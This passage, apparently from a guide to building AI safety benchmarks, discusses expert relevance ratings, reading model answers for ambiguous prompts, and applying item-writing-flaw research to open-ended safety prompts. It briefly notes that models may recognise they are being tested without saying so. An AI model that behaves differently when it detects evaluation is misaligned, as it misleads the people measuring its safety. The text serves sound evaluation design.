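In an influential 1986 guide to the method, Mary Lynn advised that with five or fewer experts, all of them should agree. This strictness makes sense because a small panel can agree by chance. If each expert rated at random, with an even chance of calling a prompt relevant, a panel of five would unanimously approve about one of the 30 prompts, and a panel of three would approve nearly four.

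Relevance ratings can mislead when the definition is vague, because experts who disagree about the definition may appear to disagree about the prompt. Prompt writers should not rate their own prompts. If the evaluator already has item-rest correlations, the raters should not see them, and they should read every prompt, whereas the review that included AIR-Bench covered only the flagged ones.

Relevant prompts can still confuse the models, and this shows only in the answers. A reader can go through the eight answers to each prompt with the scores hidden and briefly note what each model took the user to want. If five models explain how to find a new home for a neighbour's dog and three warn against poisoning it, the prompt has tested two different things, and the evaluator should rewrite it unless the ambiguity was intended. The reader can also note any answer that mentions being part of a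 test. The number of such answers is a minimum for evaluation awareness, since a model can recognise a test without saying so.

Software can check the wording of questions too, at least in multiple-choice exams. Schmucker and Moore (2025), in *The Impact of Item-Writing Flaws on Difficulty and Discrimination*, studied 7,126 science and mathematics questions from an American online learning platform. A program checked each question for 19 writing flaws, such as unclear wording, clues in the grammar, or a correct option noticeably longer than the rest. They compared the flaws with each question's difficulty and discrimination, which they estimated from the answers of 448,000 students, with at least 500 respondents per question.

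The number of flaws was related to both properties, particularly in the physical, life and earth sciences, and some flaws mattered more than others. The screening was most useful for catching questions that were too easy. This fits the list of flaws, many of which help a student guess the right option.

With 7,126 questions, a correlation of 0.023 is significant at the usual 5% level, so the study's significant link could still be too weak to identify individual bad questions. The program that marked the flaws had been 94% accurate on 271 other questions, but that figure is hard to judge without knowing how common the flaws were. If only one label in twenty should have been "flawed", a program that never marked a flaw would have been 95% accurate.

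Very little of the checklist applies to open-ended safety prompts. At least 12 of the 19 criteria concern the answer options, which open prompts don't have. The criteria on unclear wording and unfocused questions still apply, but they need judgement, because a safety prompt may be ambiguous on purpose to test whether the model responds with a clarifying question. Unnecessary detail, which is a flaw in an exam question, may make a safety prompt sound more like a real person's request.

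A checklist for open-ended prompts would need different entries. Reviewers could ask whether the prompt states a harmful intent so plainly that any model would refuse, whether it contains several requests that deserve different answers, and whether it asks for everything the rubric rewards. Schmucker and Moore's results don't show how well these checks would predict discrimination among models. These checks would probably catch AIR-Bench's garbled and cut-off prompts, but a reviewer who did not know the slang would still pass the prompt about the South Asian "bird".
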